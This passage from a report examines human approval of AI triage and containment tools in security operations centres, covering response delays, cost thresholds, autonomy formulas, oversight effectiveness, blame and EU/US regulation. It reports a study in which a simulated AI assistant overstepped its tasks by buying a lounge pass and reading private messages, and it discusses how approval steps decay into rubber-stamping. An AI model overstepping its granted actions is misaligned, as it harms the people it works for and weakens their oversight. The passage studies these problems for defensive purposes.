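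For many intrusions, approval adds little to the delay. Kutscher reports that the median intruder in 2025 went undetected for 14 days, and for espionage the median was 122 days. Waiting half an hour for an analyst adds about 0.15% to 14 days. The wait matters most when the SOC detects an intruder within minutes of entry and could still prevent the damage.

### How long a SOC takes

Response time includes detection, queueing, reading, approval and execution. ReliaQuest, which sells an automated platform, says that organisations using AI and automation contain threats in four minutes on average. For manual response, its press release gives 16 hours as an average in one place and as an upper limit in another. A year earlier, ReliaQuest had put the average for customers without automation at 6.3 hours. Manual work is unlikely to have become two and a half times slower in a year, so the figure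 probably depends heavily on which customers and incidents the company counts. It also covers the whole response, so it cannot show how much of the delay comes from approval.

The accountant's case can show each stage of the delay separately. Suppose the thief signs in at 03:00, when one analyst is on duty, and the tool recommends disabling the account. The times below are invented, but ten minutes of reading matches the lower end of what analysts in the *SherAgent* study needed.

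| Stage | Normal queue | Alert jumps the queue | Tool acts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rule matches the sign-in | 03:05 | 03:05 | 03:05 |
| Tool finishes its investigation | 03:07 | 03:07 | 03:07 |
| Analyst opens the alert | 03:32 | 03:09 | Afterwards |
| Analyst decides | 03:42 | 03:19 | Afterwards |
| Account disabled | 03:43 | 03:20 | 03:08 |

With the normal queue, the thief has 43 minutes, which is longer than the average intruder needs to reach other systems. The queue takes 25 of those minutes and reading takes ten. If the alert goes straight to the analyst, containment takes 20 minutes, which is less than both averages, and a person still approves it. Letting the tool act first reduces the time to eight minutes, but that is still too slow to stop a thief who needs only five.

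A SOC can therefore avoid much of the delay and still require approval if it prioritizes only a few alerts. Kutscher recommends treating routine malware alerts as urgent because a hand-off may follow within seconds. In a SOC with thousands of alerts a day, that advice could fill the urgent queue too. Someone must also be on duty to review urgent alerts. About a fifth of the SOCs in SANS's 2025 survey did not run around the clock, and if the accountant's company used one of them, the thief could keep access to the mailbox until morning.

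### The probability at which acting first does less harm

Suppose p is the probability that an alert is a real attack. L is the harm that a real attack does while the recommendation waits for approval, and K is the harm of containing something harmless until an analyst reverses the action. Waiting then costs p × L on average, and acting first costs (1 − p) × K. Acting first does less harm if p is higher than this:

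break-even probability = K ÷ (K + L)

The formula has the same form as Chowdhury and Tanvir's threshold for investigating an alert, but theirs uses the full loss from a missed attack. L is smaller than that because an analyst would eventually contain most of these attacks anyway. The comparison assumes that analysts review the tool's actions as carefully afterwards as they would have beforehand, so their own mistakes cause about the same loss either way.

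If the tool ends the accountant's session and requires a new confirmation by phone, a mistake wastes a few minutes, worth perhaps $20. Palo Alto Networks found that the median ransom payment in 2025 was $500,000. If 35 more minutes give a real thief a 5% chance of causing a loss that large, L is $25,000.

Isolating a hospital's patient-records server is much more expensive. Suppose doing so by mistake costs $200,000 in postponed operations and diverted ambulances before an analyst reconnects it.

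| Action and evidence | Wrong containment (K) | Waiting (L) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the accountant's session after a strange sign-in | $20 | $25,000 | 0.08% |
| Isolate the hospital server after a strange sign-in | $200,000 | $25,000 | 89% |
| Isolate the hospital server while something is encrypting its files | $200,000 | $2 million | 9% |

The tool should end the session even if its verdict is almost certainly wrong. In the earlier example of a tool that sorts 24,000 alerts a day, only about 1% of the malicious verdicts were right, which is still more than ten times the break-even probability. But a strange sign-in would almost never justify isolating the hospital server without asking. Once files are being encrypted, the threshold for isolating that server is much lower, because every minute of waiting may destroy more records. A rule that sorts actions only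 by how disruptive they are would treat both situations the same.

All the amounts except the ransom are assumptions, and a hospital may reasonably refuse to put a price on a delayed ambulance. The formula is still useful because it requires an organisation to state what harm each mistake could cause. It also shows that a long queue does not always favour acting first. If the analyst takes three hours to reach the alert, waiting gives an intruder three hours to work, but acting first keeps a wrongly isolated server offline for the same three hours.

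A SOC also needs a value for p, and it can use a tool's stated confidence only if that confidence is calibrated for that SOC.

### One mistake on thousands of computers

The calculation treats each mistake separately, but software can repeat one mistake on many computers at once. On 21 April 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus software caused it to misidentify a core Windows file as a virus. The software automatically quarantined the file on computers running a common version of Windows XP, and many of them lost their network connections and restarted repeatedly. Some hospitals in Rhode Island postponed elective operations.

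A quarantine normally has a low K, because a user can wait an hour for one file. Here the software caused harm because it removed something that many machines needed to run. An analyst approving each quarantine would probably have noticed the pattern within minutes. An organisation that lets a tool act first can get some of the same protection by limiting how many accounts or computers the tool may contain in an hour and requiring approval for any more.

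### Arrangements between approval and autonomy

A SOC can require approval only for some classes of action. Roy and Singh (2026), in *AgentSOC*, describe a system that sends response plans with a high projected impact on the business to an analyst and carries out the others. It ranks possible actions by a score:

score = 0.7 × containment value − 0.3 × business impact

In the demonstration, someone used a finance employee's stolen password to reach a database server. Isolating the employee's computer scored 0.599 (a containment value of 0.92 and an impact of 0.15), while disabling the account scored 0.498. The score doesn't include the probability of an attack, so the same action gets the same score however weak the evidence is. If the two weighted terms stand for L and K, the break-even probability for isolating the computer is about 7%. The system's confidence that the password had been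 stolen was 0.74, well above that. It ruled out a harmless explanation because its records linked no service or task to the employee, but such records can be out of date.

The demonstration took about half a second, so people would cause almost all of the delay in such a system. Roy and Singh tested it on 5,000 authentication events and an artificial network of 50 machines, which is enough to show that the parts work together but not that the actions are safe.

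Pre-authorisation moves the human decision earlier. Managers approve a playbook for a defined situation, such as ending every session of an account that signs in from two continents within an hour, and the tool then runs it without further approval. Palo Alto Networks attributes delays in containment partly to unclear ownership and manual validation, and recommends assigning explicit authority in advance for actions such as isolating a workload. The people who approve the playbook have time to examine it and test it on old incidents, which an analyst handling a live alert cannot do. But they have not seen the alert that will trigger it, so the playbook's conditions have to cover everything an analyst would have checked.

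A tool can also act at once and have a person review the action afterwards. This suits containment better than closing alerts, because users complain about a mistaken lockout but not about a missed attack. The review still needs a deadline and a named reviewer, or a minor mistake can become serious.

Putting a time limit on a measure reduces the harm if no one reviews it, but an attacker can regain access by waiting for it to expire. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026) combines temporary measures with risk classes for factories, where blocking a suspicious connection may halt production. When the evidence is weak, the system asks for stronger authentication, records sessions and increases monitoring, none of which affects the machinery. If the evidence grows, it proposes stronger steps that an operator must approve, such as temporarily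 restricting commands to the controllers.

Ghanem simulated 1,000 attacks on a small manufacturer. Attackers reached the physical process in 24.7% of them under fixed controls, 7.1% under simple threshold rules and 3.3% under the adaptive system. Mean time to containment fell by 71% compared with the fixed controls. None of these strategies could block a critical connection without approval, so the improvement in the simulation did not require removing approval for the most disruptive action. The result depends on how realistic the simulated attackers were and has not yet been confirmed in a factory.

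Commercial products already contain threats without waiting for human approval, according to the companies that sell them. Microsoft's documentation states that automatic attack disruption in Defender can disable a user account or cut a device off from others when the evidence of an attack is strong. Analysts can reverse the action afterwards. Palo Alto Networks describes AI agents that, once validated, isolate systems and revoke stolen credentials on their own. ReliaQuest promises to contain threats within five minutes and eliminate first- and second-tier work, but its press release doesn't specify which actions a customer can reserve for approval. None of these descriptions includes how often the product acts against something harmless, which a buyer needs to know to estimate the total harm from its mistakes.

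### A formula for autonomy

In *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, Ahmad Mohsin and colleagues propose a general way to decide how much a tool may do alone. They give each task an autonomy value A between 0 and 1 and divide that range into levels.

| Level | A | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 0 | Analysts do everything by hand |
| 1 | 0.2–0.4 | The tool ranks alerts and recommends, and analysts decide |
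| 2 | 0.4–0.6 | The tool prepares a response but waits for approval of critical actions |
| 3 | 0.7–0.8 | The tool carries out defined tasks and involves analysts in exceptions |
| 4 | 0.9–1.0 | The tool handles whole incidents, including ransomware, and analysts audit it |

The value comes from the task's complexity C, its risk R and the analysts' trust in the tool T, each between 0 and 1:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

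The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much complexity and risk count. Human involvement is whatever remains, 1 − A. Trust is itself a weighted average of how well the tool explains itself (E), its past performance (P) and its certainty (1 − U), with weights that add up to 1:

T = α₁E + α₂P + α₃(1 − U)

Suppose isolating the hospital server has a complexity of 0.5 and a risk of 1, the maximum, and both weights are 0.5. With a trust of 0.3, A is 0.475, so the tool must wait for approval. With a trust of 0.9, A rises to 0.925, and the tool may isolate the server by itself. At full trust, A is 1 for any action, however dangerous.

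This makes the result depend heavily on trust, which is a poor substitute for accuracy. With equal weights, a tool that explains itself perfectly, is always certain and has always been wrong gets a trust score of 0.67. For a task of maximum complexity and risk, its autonomy score is also 0.67, just below level 3. In the trivia experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people more willing to accept wrong answers, so a tool could gain autonomy from the same explanations that hide its mistakes.

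The formula's risk term, R, doesn't distinguish the risk of acting from the risk of waiting. When ransomware is encrypting a hospital server, both risks are high. A high R always reduces autonomy, even though the risk of waiting is a reason to act sooner. The formula also has no term for the probability of an attack, the expected delay or whether anyone can undo the action. It therefore gives the same autonomy at noon, with seven analysts on shift, as at three in the morning with none. If both weights are 1, a complex, risky task and an untrusted tool produce a meaningless autonomy of −1.

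The framework's written advice, which is better than its arithmetic, is that a new tool should begin by observing and gain authority only as its accuracy becomes clear. A SOC could do this by measuring p for each class of alert and comparing it with the break-even probability for each action.

### When people write the rules in advance

Pre-authorisation works only if somebody is willing to make the decision beforehand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 Americans who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated AI assistant through a day of emails, travel and payments. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks they had given it and seven went beyond those tasks, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

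One group approved or rejected every action. In the second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest, including all seven excessive ones, to the participant. The third group wrote four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Participants who decided on every action blocked 60% of the excessive ones, compared with 54% for those with the AI reviewer and 40% (97 of 245) for those who wrote rules. After adjustment, the gap between the first and third groups was about 20 percentage points, with a margin of error from 8 to 32 points.

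However, participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which sent 199 of the 245 excessive actions back to them, and they then approved 133 of those. The rules that settled the decision in advance blocked 31 excessive actions and let 15 through. This 67% blocking rate is slightly higher than the rate when participants approved each action, but the people who chose "never" may have been stricter, and their rules also blocked 11 necessary actions. The experiment is therefore better evidence against rules that postpone the decision than against pre-authorisation.

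Yan cannot explain why people approved so much more after writing an "ask" rule. They accepted 67% of the excessive actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Setting a rule may have made people feel that the matter was already under control, and all three groups reported feeling highly in control. The study also added participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the gap was still 25 points among those assigned at random.

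Unlike these participants, SOC managers can write narrower rules than "spending money", test them on past incidents and revise them. But a cautious manager may still mark every containment action "ask" and consider this a policy, though it only returns the decision to the night shift. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which a person can cancel the action. This is level 6 on the older ten-level scale, and it protects the accountant only if an analyst is watching the screen during the countdown.

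Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 analysts about two stages of incident response. The analysts preferred work to be either entirely human or fully automated and had little desire for anything in between, such as a recommend-only tool. Their preference is not evidence that these arrangements perform better, and they may simply find it tedious to approve someone else's conclusions. Still, it fits the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that people and AI did better when each handled a different part of the task.

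For containment, a SOC could let the tool end suspicious sessions by itself and have analysts decide whether to isolate important servers. Tilbury and Flowerday advise introducing automation gradually so that analysts accept it. Gradual introduction also lets a SOC count the tool's mistakes on low-impact, reversible actions before allowing it to take more disruptive ones.

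## Responsibility for approved decisions and what the rules require

The approval record names the analyst who approved a tool's action or, if the tool acted without waiting for approval, the manager who authorised its playbook in advance. An investigator can therefore see who could have prevented the action. An auditor can use the record to confirm that only authorised staff approve containment, and a locked-out accountant can use it to find out who has to explain the decision.

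An analyst who has to explain a decision does not necessarily deserve blame for it. Suppose an analyst approved closing the accountant's alert, and three weeks later someone discovers the thief's forwarding rule. The approval record makes the analyst the obvious first person to ask. But it doesn't show whether the analyst could open the mailbox records or had 200 other tickets waiting, and whether any blame is fair depends on facts like these.

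### What an analyst with two minutes can answer for

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a person oversees an AI system effectively only if they meet four conditions. They need causal power, meaning they can make a real difference to the system or its effects, and epistemic access, meaning they know enough about the situation to recognise a risk and which action would avert it. They also need self-control, meaning they can choose any available action and carry it out, and fitting intentions, meaning they want to reduce the risk. The first three conditions are also what makes someone morally responsible, so on this account effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

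An analyst with two minutes for each alert would review 240 alerts in an eight-hour shift. Such an analyst usually has causal power, because rejecting a closure keeps the alert open. But if rejected tickets go into a queue that nobody reads, the analyst has what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, a choice that only seems to make a difference.

Epistemic access is the condition most likely to fail. In two minutes, a reviewer can compare a travel booking with the country of a login if both are on the screen, but can't search three systems for something the summary left out, since a proper investigation takes ten minutes or more.

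The analyst could spend ten minutes on each alert, but would then finish 48 and leave 192 unread. They have to neglect some alerts and can only choose which. Boredom limits self-control too. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. An analyst's mind probably wanders in the same way by the sixth hour of near-identical benign verdicts.

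Most analysts presumably want to catch attacks, but a SOC can give them reasons to act against that goal. If it judges them by how many tickets they close, checking carefully counts against them. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after overruling a system may let an output stand when they lack a good explanation for rejecting it. Many SOCs could create this problem by accident if they require a written reason to reject a recommendation but only a click to approve one. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers can encourage the right intentions by making the work motivating and satisfying.

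On this account, the analyst is not morally responsible for missing the forwarding rule, because they lacked the knowledge to find it and the time to get that knowledge. The same facts also show that the approval step was ineffective, so the employer can't consistently describe it as a working safeguard and then use the lack of time as an excuse when it fails.

An analyst who ticks a box marked "evidence reviewed" without opening the evidence is still responsible for a false statement, however long the queue. So is an analyst who had fourteen minutes and approved without opening anything. The manager who set the pace can share responsibility, because they knew the volume of alerts and could have asked for fewer approvals. The conditions do not specify how much time is enough. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave terms such as "sufficient" vague because the answer differs from one job to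 another, so an employer and an analyst could both cite the conditions in the same dispute.

### Feeling responsible

An approval record assigns responsibility to the person who approved, whether or not they feel responsible. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen listed six actions each time, but an AI system greyed out those it classified as unsafe, leaving some participants with six choices and others with four, two or one. Everyone could also reject all the actions. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash so that all participants experienced a failure.

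Participants with only one action felt less responsible for the crash than those in any other group. They also felt that they had known less and contributed less to the outcome. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly, so two actions were enough to remove most of the difference. Participants with a single action rejected it in about 3% of decisions.

An analyst who can only approve or reject one proposal is in nearly the same position as that group. The analyst named on the ticket would then not feel that the decision was theirs, and would be less likely to check it carefully. Offering two real alternatives, such as ending the session or disabling the account, might help. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could abuse this by adding a useless second option, which would make people feel responsible without giving them more control.

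The participants were not trained overseers, and nobody was in danger. The AI never removed the right action until the last emergency, so people with a single choice had little reason to reject it. The experiment shows how restricting people's choices affects how responsible they feel, but it can't show whether feeling responsible makes them check more carefully.

### The nearest person takes the blame

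In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the human in an automated system can take the blame for a failure over which they had little control, protecting the system's reputation. The title refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers attributed the accident to human error, although managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where it began and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. The operators acted on a misleading display, much like an analyst who approves a closure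 after reading a summary that omits the forwarding rule.

The same thing happened more recently in Arizona, where a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Uber's software failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off whenever that software was driving. The safety driver was looking down, possibly at a streamed television programme. When Elish wrote, the driver still faced possible charges. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

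Blaming the operator is unfair, and it can also leave the tool's fault uncorrected. If a SOC concludes that the analyst was careless, it can discipline or retrain that person and close the inquiry, and the tool will go on omitting mailbox rules from its summaries. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes a broader version of this problem, in which AI systems take over judging evidence while people remain accountable for the judgments.

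Elish does not claim that every automated system has a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the blame went to the manufacturer. The technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and the accidents became public only after months of investigation. In Elish's own cases, by contrast, the operators had a visible chance to intervene and the accidents became public immediately.

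An approval button gives every analyst a visible chance to intervene, and it records who approved an action and when. This makes misplaced blame likely in a SOC, though Elish's examples concern publicity rather than court decisions. A SOC can protect its analysts by keeping a copy of what the tool displayed and a record of which sources it searched, so that an investigator can see what information the analyst had.

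### Rules that make a weak tool acceptable

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, makes the more radical argument that requiring human oversight can itself do harm. Of the 41 policies Green examined from around the world, 20 restrict decisions made solely by automated means, 14 emphasise that people keep their discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human input. According to Green, most research shows that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies expects of them. They follow bad advice, and when they overrule an algorithm they often make the result worse.

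If that is right, the policies are worse than useless, because they let an agency adopt an algorithm that nobody would trust alone by adding a reviewer who can't correct it. Green's clearest example is a 2016 judgment of the Wisconsin Supreme Court about software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The court doubted the software's accuracy but allowed judges to use it in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion. It then upheld one man's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the software can't improve sentencing if it isn't allowed to change any decision.

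The same reasoning lets vendors and managers promote a tool as better than people, then point to the person who checks it when someone asks about its errors. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators, although the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

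If a vendor has never measured how many attacks its SOC assistant labels benign, that gap matters a great deal when the analyst approving closures has two minutes and sees only the tool's summary. A company buying the tool can dismiss the gap because it has been promised that an analyst approves every closure.

Green cites a child-welfare service in Pennsylvania where staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. In Microsoft's phishing trial, just over half of the analysts caught an attack that the agent had wrongly cleared. These results support Green's claim that people can't reliably correct these tools, but not the stronger claim that they can't correct them at all. Green also writes about courts, police and welfare offices, where decisions about people may depend on values as well as facts. Most alerts have a correct answer that an investigation could in principle find, so a SOC can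 test its reviewers more easily than a court can.

Green's remedy suits a SOC well. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use in writing and show by experiment that people can oversee it. It would test the arrangement first on members of the public, then on practitioners, and keep monitoring it afterwards. Green would also require public approval. That makes little sense for a private company's security tools, but a board of directors could review the same evidence.

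### What a named person is still good for

One reply to both critics is deterrence, since people who must answer for a decision have a reason to take care over it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found some support for this in a flight-simulator study published in 2000. Students made fewer automation-bias errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions, but they had gauges they could check at a glance. Answering for accuracy also differs from having one's name on a ticket that nobody will reopen. Deterrence can therefore improve checking only when analysts already have the evidence and time to check.

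A better argument for naming a responsible person is that it lets people contest decisions. The accountant who is locked out on the last day of the quarter can call someone who has the power to restore the account and must listen to the explanation. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because a machine can't answer to society in the same way. Green objects that a right to human review puts the burden on people after the harm has occurred, and that many lack the means to use it. An employee who can call a help desk is better placed to contest a decision than someone refused a welfare benefit. But the ability to contest decisions helps only with mistaken containment, because a missed attack doesn't prompt anyone to call.

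The third reply concerns local knowledge, such as knowing about the conference abroad. Green acknowledges that rigid rules can't adapt to unusual cases and that this is a good reason for human discretion. But it doesn't justify sending every alert to an outside contractor who knows nothing about the company. Green proposes leaving decisions that need little discretion mainly to the algorithm, if it has proved trustworthy, and having people lead on the rest.

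### Where the rules stand in December 2026

Three European laws affect approvals in a SOC. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data, and the NIS2 directive sets cybersecurity duties for organisations in important sectors. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publish guidance that private companies are generally not required to follow.

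| Rule | Status | Must a person approve each action? | Must the organisation show that the review works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Adopted, but not yet applicable | No, apart from one rule on biometric identification | Partly, through a documented assessment for high-risk systems |
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | Only for decisions with serious effects on a person, with exceptions | Yes, in a dispute over whether a person really decided |
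| NIS2 | In force through national laws | No | Not specifically, but it must assess its security measures |
| NIST AI framework | Voluntary | No | No, but NIST recommends assessing oversight |
| Allied guidance on AI agents | Advisory | No, but it recommends approval where errors are costly | No |

### The AI Act

Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text quoted by Sterz and colleagues, overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it, which the Article calls automation bias.

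Laws rarely name a psychological bias, and Sterz and colleagues find naming one out of place because exhaustion, low motivation and other biases can matter just as much. More seriously, making people aware of a bias does little to reduce it, as with Skitka's students. A provider could meet this part of the Article with a training slide without reducing the bias.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where two competent people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, the provider's technical documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures, but the Act does not specify how many errors an overseer must catch.

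Most SOC tools probably fall outside the Article. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components of critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supply, but Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, states that components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes" do not qualify. Recitals aren't binding, but courts use them to interpret the law. The exclusion wouldn't cover a tool that also shuts a valve to prevent an explosion at a gas plant, because that is a second purpose.

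*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, narrows the category further. According to its preamble, a safety component must be intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems meant only for user assistance, efficiency or automation do not count.

A SOC tool could still be high-risk because the list also covers systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. A tool that examines one strange login is unlikely to qualify, but one that continuously scores each employee's risk of stealing data might, particularly if managers use the score in disciplinary cases. Buyers should therefore check what the vendor says the product is for, not just whether it is sold as security software.

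Even for such tools, Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The amendment that postponed it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, the National Law Review reports. For AI embedded in regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation. The delay was partly due to late technical standards. These are meant to turn the Act's general requirements into something a provider can test, so as of December 2026 there is still no agreed way to measure "effective" oversight.

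The Article 4 duty does apply to ordinary SOC tools now, because it covers every organisation that uses AI at work, whatever the risk. It originally required organisations to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. The 2026 amendment weakened this, so they now have to take measures to help staff develop it. An organisation can comply by offering a course, without checking whether its analysts can then recognise a wrong verdict.

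### The GDPR and a disabled account

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Disabling the accountant's account for an hour probably doesn't have such an effect. European regulators look for consequences such as prolonged impact, exclusion, or serious disadvantage at work. If the account stays locked for weeks and the accountant loses pay or faces dismissal, Article 22 could well apply.

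The GDPR also allows exceptions, for example where national or EU law authorises the automated decision and protects the person's interests. Its preamble mentions fraud monitoring and the security of a service as purposes for which legislators may authorise such decisions. So the GDPR generally doesn't prevent a SOC from letting a tool end suspicious sessions by itself. It becomes important when a security measure turns into a decision about someone's job.

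Regulators do not accept an analyst's recorded approval as proof that a decision was not solely automated. Green quotes European guidance from 2018 that oversight must be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture", and the British regulator's view that a rubber stamp does not take a decision outside Article 22. Under the European guidance, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. An analyst who can reject the recommendation but sees only the summary would have the authority but would not have considered all the data. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now defines a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it.

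In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the distinction to drivers whose accounts Uber had disabled for suspected fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court held that the company had not shown their involvement to be more than symbolic. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when accepting or refusing a customer. By analogy, a security company's verdict could count as the decision if its client almost always acts on it, although no court seems to have tested this for a SOC.

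For security alerts, the rate at which analysts agree with an algorithm is a poor test of whether they are really deciding, though some guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that they are not. If 999 of 1,000 benign verdicts are right, a careful reviewer will agree with nearly all of them, and a quota of rejections would only produce mistakes. A company defending its review needs to show what its analysts would do with a wrong recommendation, for instance by testing them with seeded cases.

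The 2026 amendment did not change the GDPR. Its Article 22 offers little protection against missed attacks because it concerns decisions about people. It can help an accountant whose account a tool wrongly disabled, but it wasn't designed for cases where the SOC overlooks a stolen password.

### Who answers for the security system

NIS2 places responsibility higher up, with the management body of each organisation it covers. That body must approve the cybersecurity measures and oversee their implementation, and it can be liable for failures. The organisation must also have procedures to assess whether its measures are effective. The directive doesn't mention AI triage, but if a board relies on analyst approval as one of its main safeguards, it would be odd to leave it out of the assessment. This is close to Green's remedy because the people who chose the arrangement have to justify it.

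Many legal systems also make employers liable to outsiders for mistakes that employees make in the course of their work, so an analyst's signature doesn't usually transfer the company's liability to the analyst. The analyst can still lose their job over it, which is the kind of blame that Elish describes and that these laws do little to prevent.

American and allied guidance is more specific about security work but has no legal force of its own. The guidance on AI agents and the guidance on SIEM and SOAR platforms, from the Australian Signals Directorate, CISA and their partners, keep a role for people alongside automation. In December 2025 CISA and its partners also published principles for AI in industrial control systems, which advise operators to keep human oversight of systems that could endanger people. All three help a SOC decide where to involve a person, but even following them exactly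 does not ensure that the approver reads the logs.

NIST comes closest to asking whether the person is effective. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, recommends that organisations define, assess and document both their human oversight processes and the proficiency of the people who operate AI systems. Assessment matters most, because an organisation can define and document an approval step without learning how well it works. The framework does not prescribe a test or a pass mark, so each SOC has to choose its own. In December 2025 NIST released a preliminary draft of a companion profile for cybersecurity, which includes the use of AI in cyber defence.

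## Measuring and strengthening actual validation

A SOC has to repeat whatever test it chooses, because people may check less carefully as they get used to a tool. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Jonas Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026 and asked each to rate five risks of using LLMs in a SOC, including hallucinations and data leaks. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost every interview, mainly because it could lead to missed attacks. A few admitted that they did not always verify an LLM's output.

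The interviewees attributed over-reliance to seven human factors. Analysts with little expertise trust suggestions more than senior analysts do, and exhausted ones have less capacity to question them. Time pressure tempts analysts to accept the output as a shortcut. LLMs can give a coherent explanation for a wrong answer, and people feel less accountable for a decision they share with an AI. Over time, constant use weakens the ability to check independently, and growing trust turns into routine acceptance.

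One SOC manager described how that last change might come about. People use an LLM in daily life and it works, so they start using it for security, where it also works. At some point "they skip the review, because it's easier", and then they skip it again, until the LLM is making more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing. Thurner and colleagues class this as the manager's expectation, not something that had already happened, and warn that participants may have overstated how thoroughly they check. The interviews are good evidence that practitioners worry about a decline, but they cannot show how fast it happens.

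### Losing the ability to check

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation removes the practice its supervisors need. Designers automate the routine work and leave a person to watch the system and take over when it fails. That person no longer maintains their skill through routine work, yet the cases left to them are harder than average. Bainbridge added that the first supervisors of an automated plant can draw on what they learned by running it manually, but later supervisors lack that experience.

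Many analysts who now review AI verdicts learned triage by hand. One analyst in the interviews expected the next generation to depend completely on LLMs, and asked, "How many people can still read a conventional map nowadays?" The measured evidence of skill loss comes from other fields.

In medicine, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. Before AI assistance became routine, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. After it became routine, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. Critics replied that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. The number of adenomas found per examination and the detection of advanced growths also did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors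 had lost skill.

*Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment in which 52 novice software engineers learned an unfamiliar code library. Those with AI help had a weaker understanding afterward and were worse at reading and debugging code, and they did not work significantly faster. The experiment shows that AI help can stop people from gaining a skill, which matters most for junior analysts. It does not show that experts lose skills they already have.

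According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), people who had briefly used AI assistance in mathematics and reading gave up sooner and did worse immediately after it was removed. The paper cautions that these results do not establish lasting loss, and it cites another experiment that detected no later decline. In logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone. How often they asked mattered less than how much reasoning they still did themselves. If that holds in a SOC, an analyst who lets the tool fetch logs but interprets them personally should lose less skill than one who reads only the tool's verdict.

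### Overrides, minutes and opened logs

The override rate is the share of recommendations that analysts reject. It is easy to calculate, but a rate near zero can mean either that the tool is excellent or that the analyst approves everything. Kasneci and Kasneci warn against confusing the two. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes safeguards for AI that writes, defends and tests software, goes further and argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. That is too strict over short periods. If one verdict in 1,000 is wrong, an analyst who reviews 300 has a 74% chance of seeing no errors. Over 10,000 verdicts, never overriding would be strong evidence that the analyst was not reviewing.

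A higher override rate is not necessarily better either. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 verdicts, ten of them wrong, and two analysts each override 1% of the verdicts. One rejects eight wrong verdicts and two right ones, while the other rejects ten at random and probably catches none of the errors.

A falling correction rate can be especially misleading. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, points out that institutions respond only to the errors they detect. If a tool makes ten errors and the analysts' catch rate drops from 80% to 40%, they report four errors instead of eight, and six get through instead of two. A manager would see half as many corrections and might conclude that the tool had improved.

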